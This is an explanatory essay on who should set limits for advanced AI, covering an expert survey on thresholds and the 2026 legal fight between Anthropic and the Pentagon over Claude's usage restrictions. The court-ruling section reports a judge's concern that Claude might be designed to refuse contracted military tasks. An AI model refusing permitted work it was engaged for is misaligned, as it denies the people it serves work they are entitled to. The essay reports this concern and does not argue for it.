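Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked directly who should set the limits. The study, from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed 166 of 379 invited experts in autumn 2024. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Almost 130 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds, with these average scores:

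- AI companies alone: −1.43
- companies alone for now, but governments eventually: −1.03
- governments alone: −0.42
- governments and companies together: −0.03
- panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people: 1.08

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds was the least popular of the 98 in the survey. The experts were more willing to let companies judge whether a system had exceeded a threshold (0.79), though they preferred state actors (0.89) and especially accredited third parties (1.28). The scores for setting and judging are not fully comparable, because the statements about setting thresholds included the word "solely". Many experts may be happy for a company to test its own model if somebody else checks the results.

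Respondents also agreed that a company should pause if its model crossed a red line (1.27), which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. But they were evenly balanced (0.00) on a strict rule against deploying a system whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

The support for panels is limited evidence, because people can easily agree that everyone should have a say without agreeing on who chooses the members or what happens when they disagree. About 70% of the people invited belonged to an OECD network that advises on AI policy, so they may be more likely than others to favor such panels. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable, since it did not include a question about whether to have them.

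### What the public has said

There is much less evidence on whom the public would trust with these decisions. The Oxford study included an online consultation open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, so it is weak evidence of public opinion. In its poll on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute mainly asked Americans what to forbid. The pollsters named scientists as the judges of safety, but respondents might have accepted a regulator or a parliament just as readily.

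Regulators in other industries have sometimes inferred what risks the public will accept from the risks people already take, such as driving. The experts in the Oxford survey neither supported nor opposed doing this for AI (−0.02). One problem is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the AI model that helped cause it.

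A citizens' assembly could provide a more considered view than a poll. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, let them question experts over several days and ask them for recommendations. Members could discuss, for example, whether finding an abducted child justifies scanning a crowd. But the organisers' choice of experts and questions would still influence the recommendations, and a government could ignore them.

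### The case for companies

Developers know their models best and are usually the first to see that something is wrong. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had become critically dangerous, it told the public within a day. A regulator would have needed access to an unreleased model to reach the same conclusion. Companies can also change a threshold in weeks, while the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, which was quick for a law, took almost a year from the scandal that prompted it.

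A company profits from releasing a model, but other people bear most of the damage if it causes a disaster. For example, a hypothetical release might earn a company $500 million but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the profit. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Leaving aside any benefits to users, the release would on average benefit the company at everyone else's expense.

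This conflict of interest can affect even managers who sincerely want to be careful, because they may find the optimistic estimate more convincing when a launch depends on it. In the Oxford survey, experts gave their second-highest score (1.54) to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

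The conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let a company set its own limit or make the final decision on whether it has complied, but a weaker reason to bar it from running the first tests, as long as outsiders can repeat them.

### The case for regulators and legislatures

A regulator makes no money from selling models. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote its rules, and courts can overturn its decisions. A law can also bind every competitor at once, which addresses the problem Anthropic describes, that a company pausing alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead.

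Governments may lack the expertise, though, and some experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues thought independent specialists would make better auditors for this reason. Governments can also be slow even when the law sets a deadline, as the Commission was with its first review of the bans. A regulator could hire specialists or rely on accredited laboratories, so neither problem is a good reason to let companies set the limit.

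A more serious difficulty is that governments want to use AI themselves. A ministry that wants to watch a population or win a war has its own conflict of interest when it decides which kinds of surveillance or weapons are acceptable. The AI Act excludes national security from its scope, so it does not prevent governments from deciding whether their own uses of AI in that field are acceptable.

### The case for the people exposed

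The people who would suffer a harm have a claim to be heard, and neither developers nor officials can make that claim for them. They may also know things experts miss. For example, a parent wrongly accused of benefit fraud can describe what it is like to lose an income for months while trying to challenge a score that nobody will explain.

Some participants in the Oxford survey objected that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. That is a good objection to asking a random group of citizens whether a hacking test is valid. But scientific training does not settle which harms matter most or how much danger to tolerate for a given benefit, so the objection is a poor reason not to ask citizens those questions.

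Deciding who counts as exposed is harder. The passengers at a station with face recognition cameras are a fairly definite group, but a pandemic could reach anyone, including billions of people who can't vote in the country where the developer is based. No assembly could represent them all, and a national assembly might accept a risk that falls mostly on foreigners.

These arguments favour different people for different decisions. Legislatures are best placed to name harms and approve limits, after hearing from the people affected. Accredited outsiders should check the tests that companies run, and a regulator should be able to order a stop. But this arrangement depends on a government willing to restrain itself as well as companies, an issue Anthropic and the US military fought over in 2026.

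### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

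That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

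Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". One of his deputies, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The military could hardly make such calls during a battle. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

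Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic had become "an unacceptable national security threat". Both sides therefore thought they were refusing an unacceptable risk. Anthropic saw that risk in two uses of its model, while the department saw it in relying on a supplier that might object.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

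Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court in both California and Washington on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

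In California, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allowed. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

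In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

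The rulings concern different laws, and both allow the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. They differ more on whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. That evidence largely answers the worry about a hidden off switch. It answers Katsas's worry about design less fully, because Anthropic trains each new model before handing it over, although the department tests every one before using it.

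By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

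### What a private red line can do

Anthropic made only two of the four decisions, naming the harms and setting the limits. It could not tell whether the department was respecting those limits, because it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude recorded for them. It also could not stop a forbidden use, and the limits existed only in the contract.

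Anthropic's real power was to refuse a new contract, which covered only its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. How much this matters depends on the reason for the refusal. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, withholding it prevents Claude's mistakes, whatever other companies do. But if the objection is that mass surveillance violates people's privacy, surveillance using a rival's model would violate it just as much.

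Hegseth also complained that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. He had a point, because nobody voted for Amodei, and another company might use the same freedom to refuse something most citizens want their army to do. But Hegseth was not neutral either, since he led the department that wanted to use the model. His standard of "all lawful uses" also left the limit to existing law, which Anthropic considered out of date.

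Congress could resolve much of this by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons are legal. Its limits would bind the department and all of the department's suppliers, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for them. The courts have ruled on how the government may treat a company that refuses to supply AI for these uses, but not on whether the uses themselves are acceptable.
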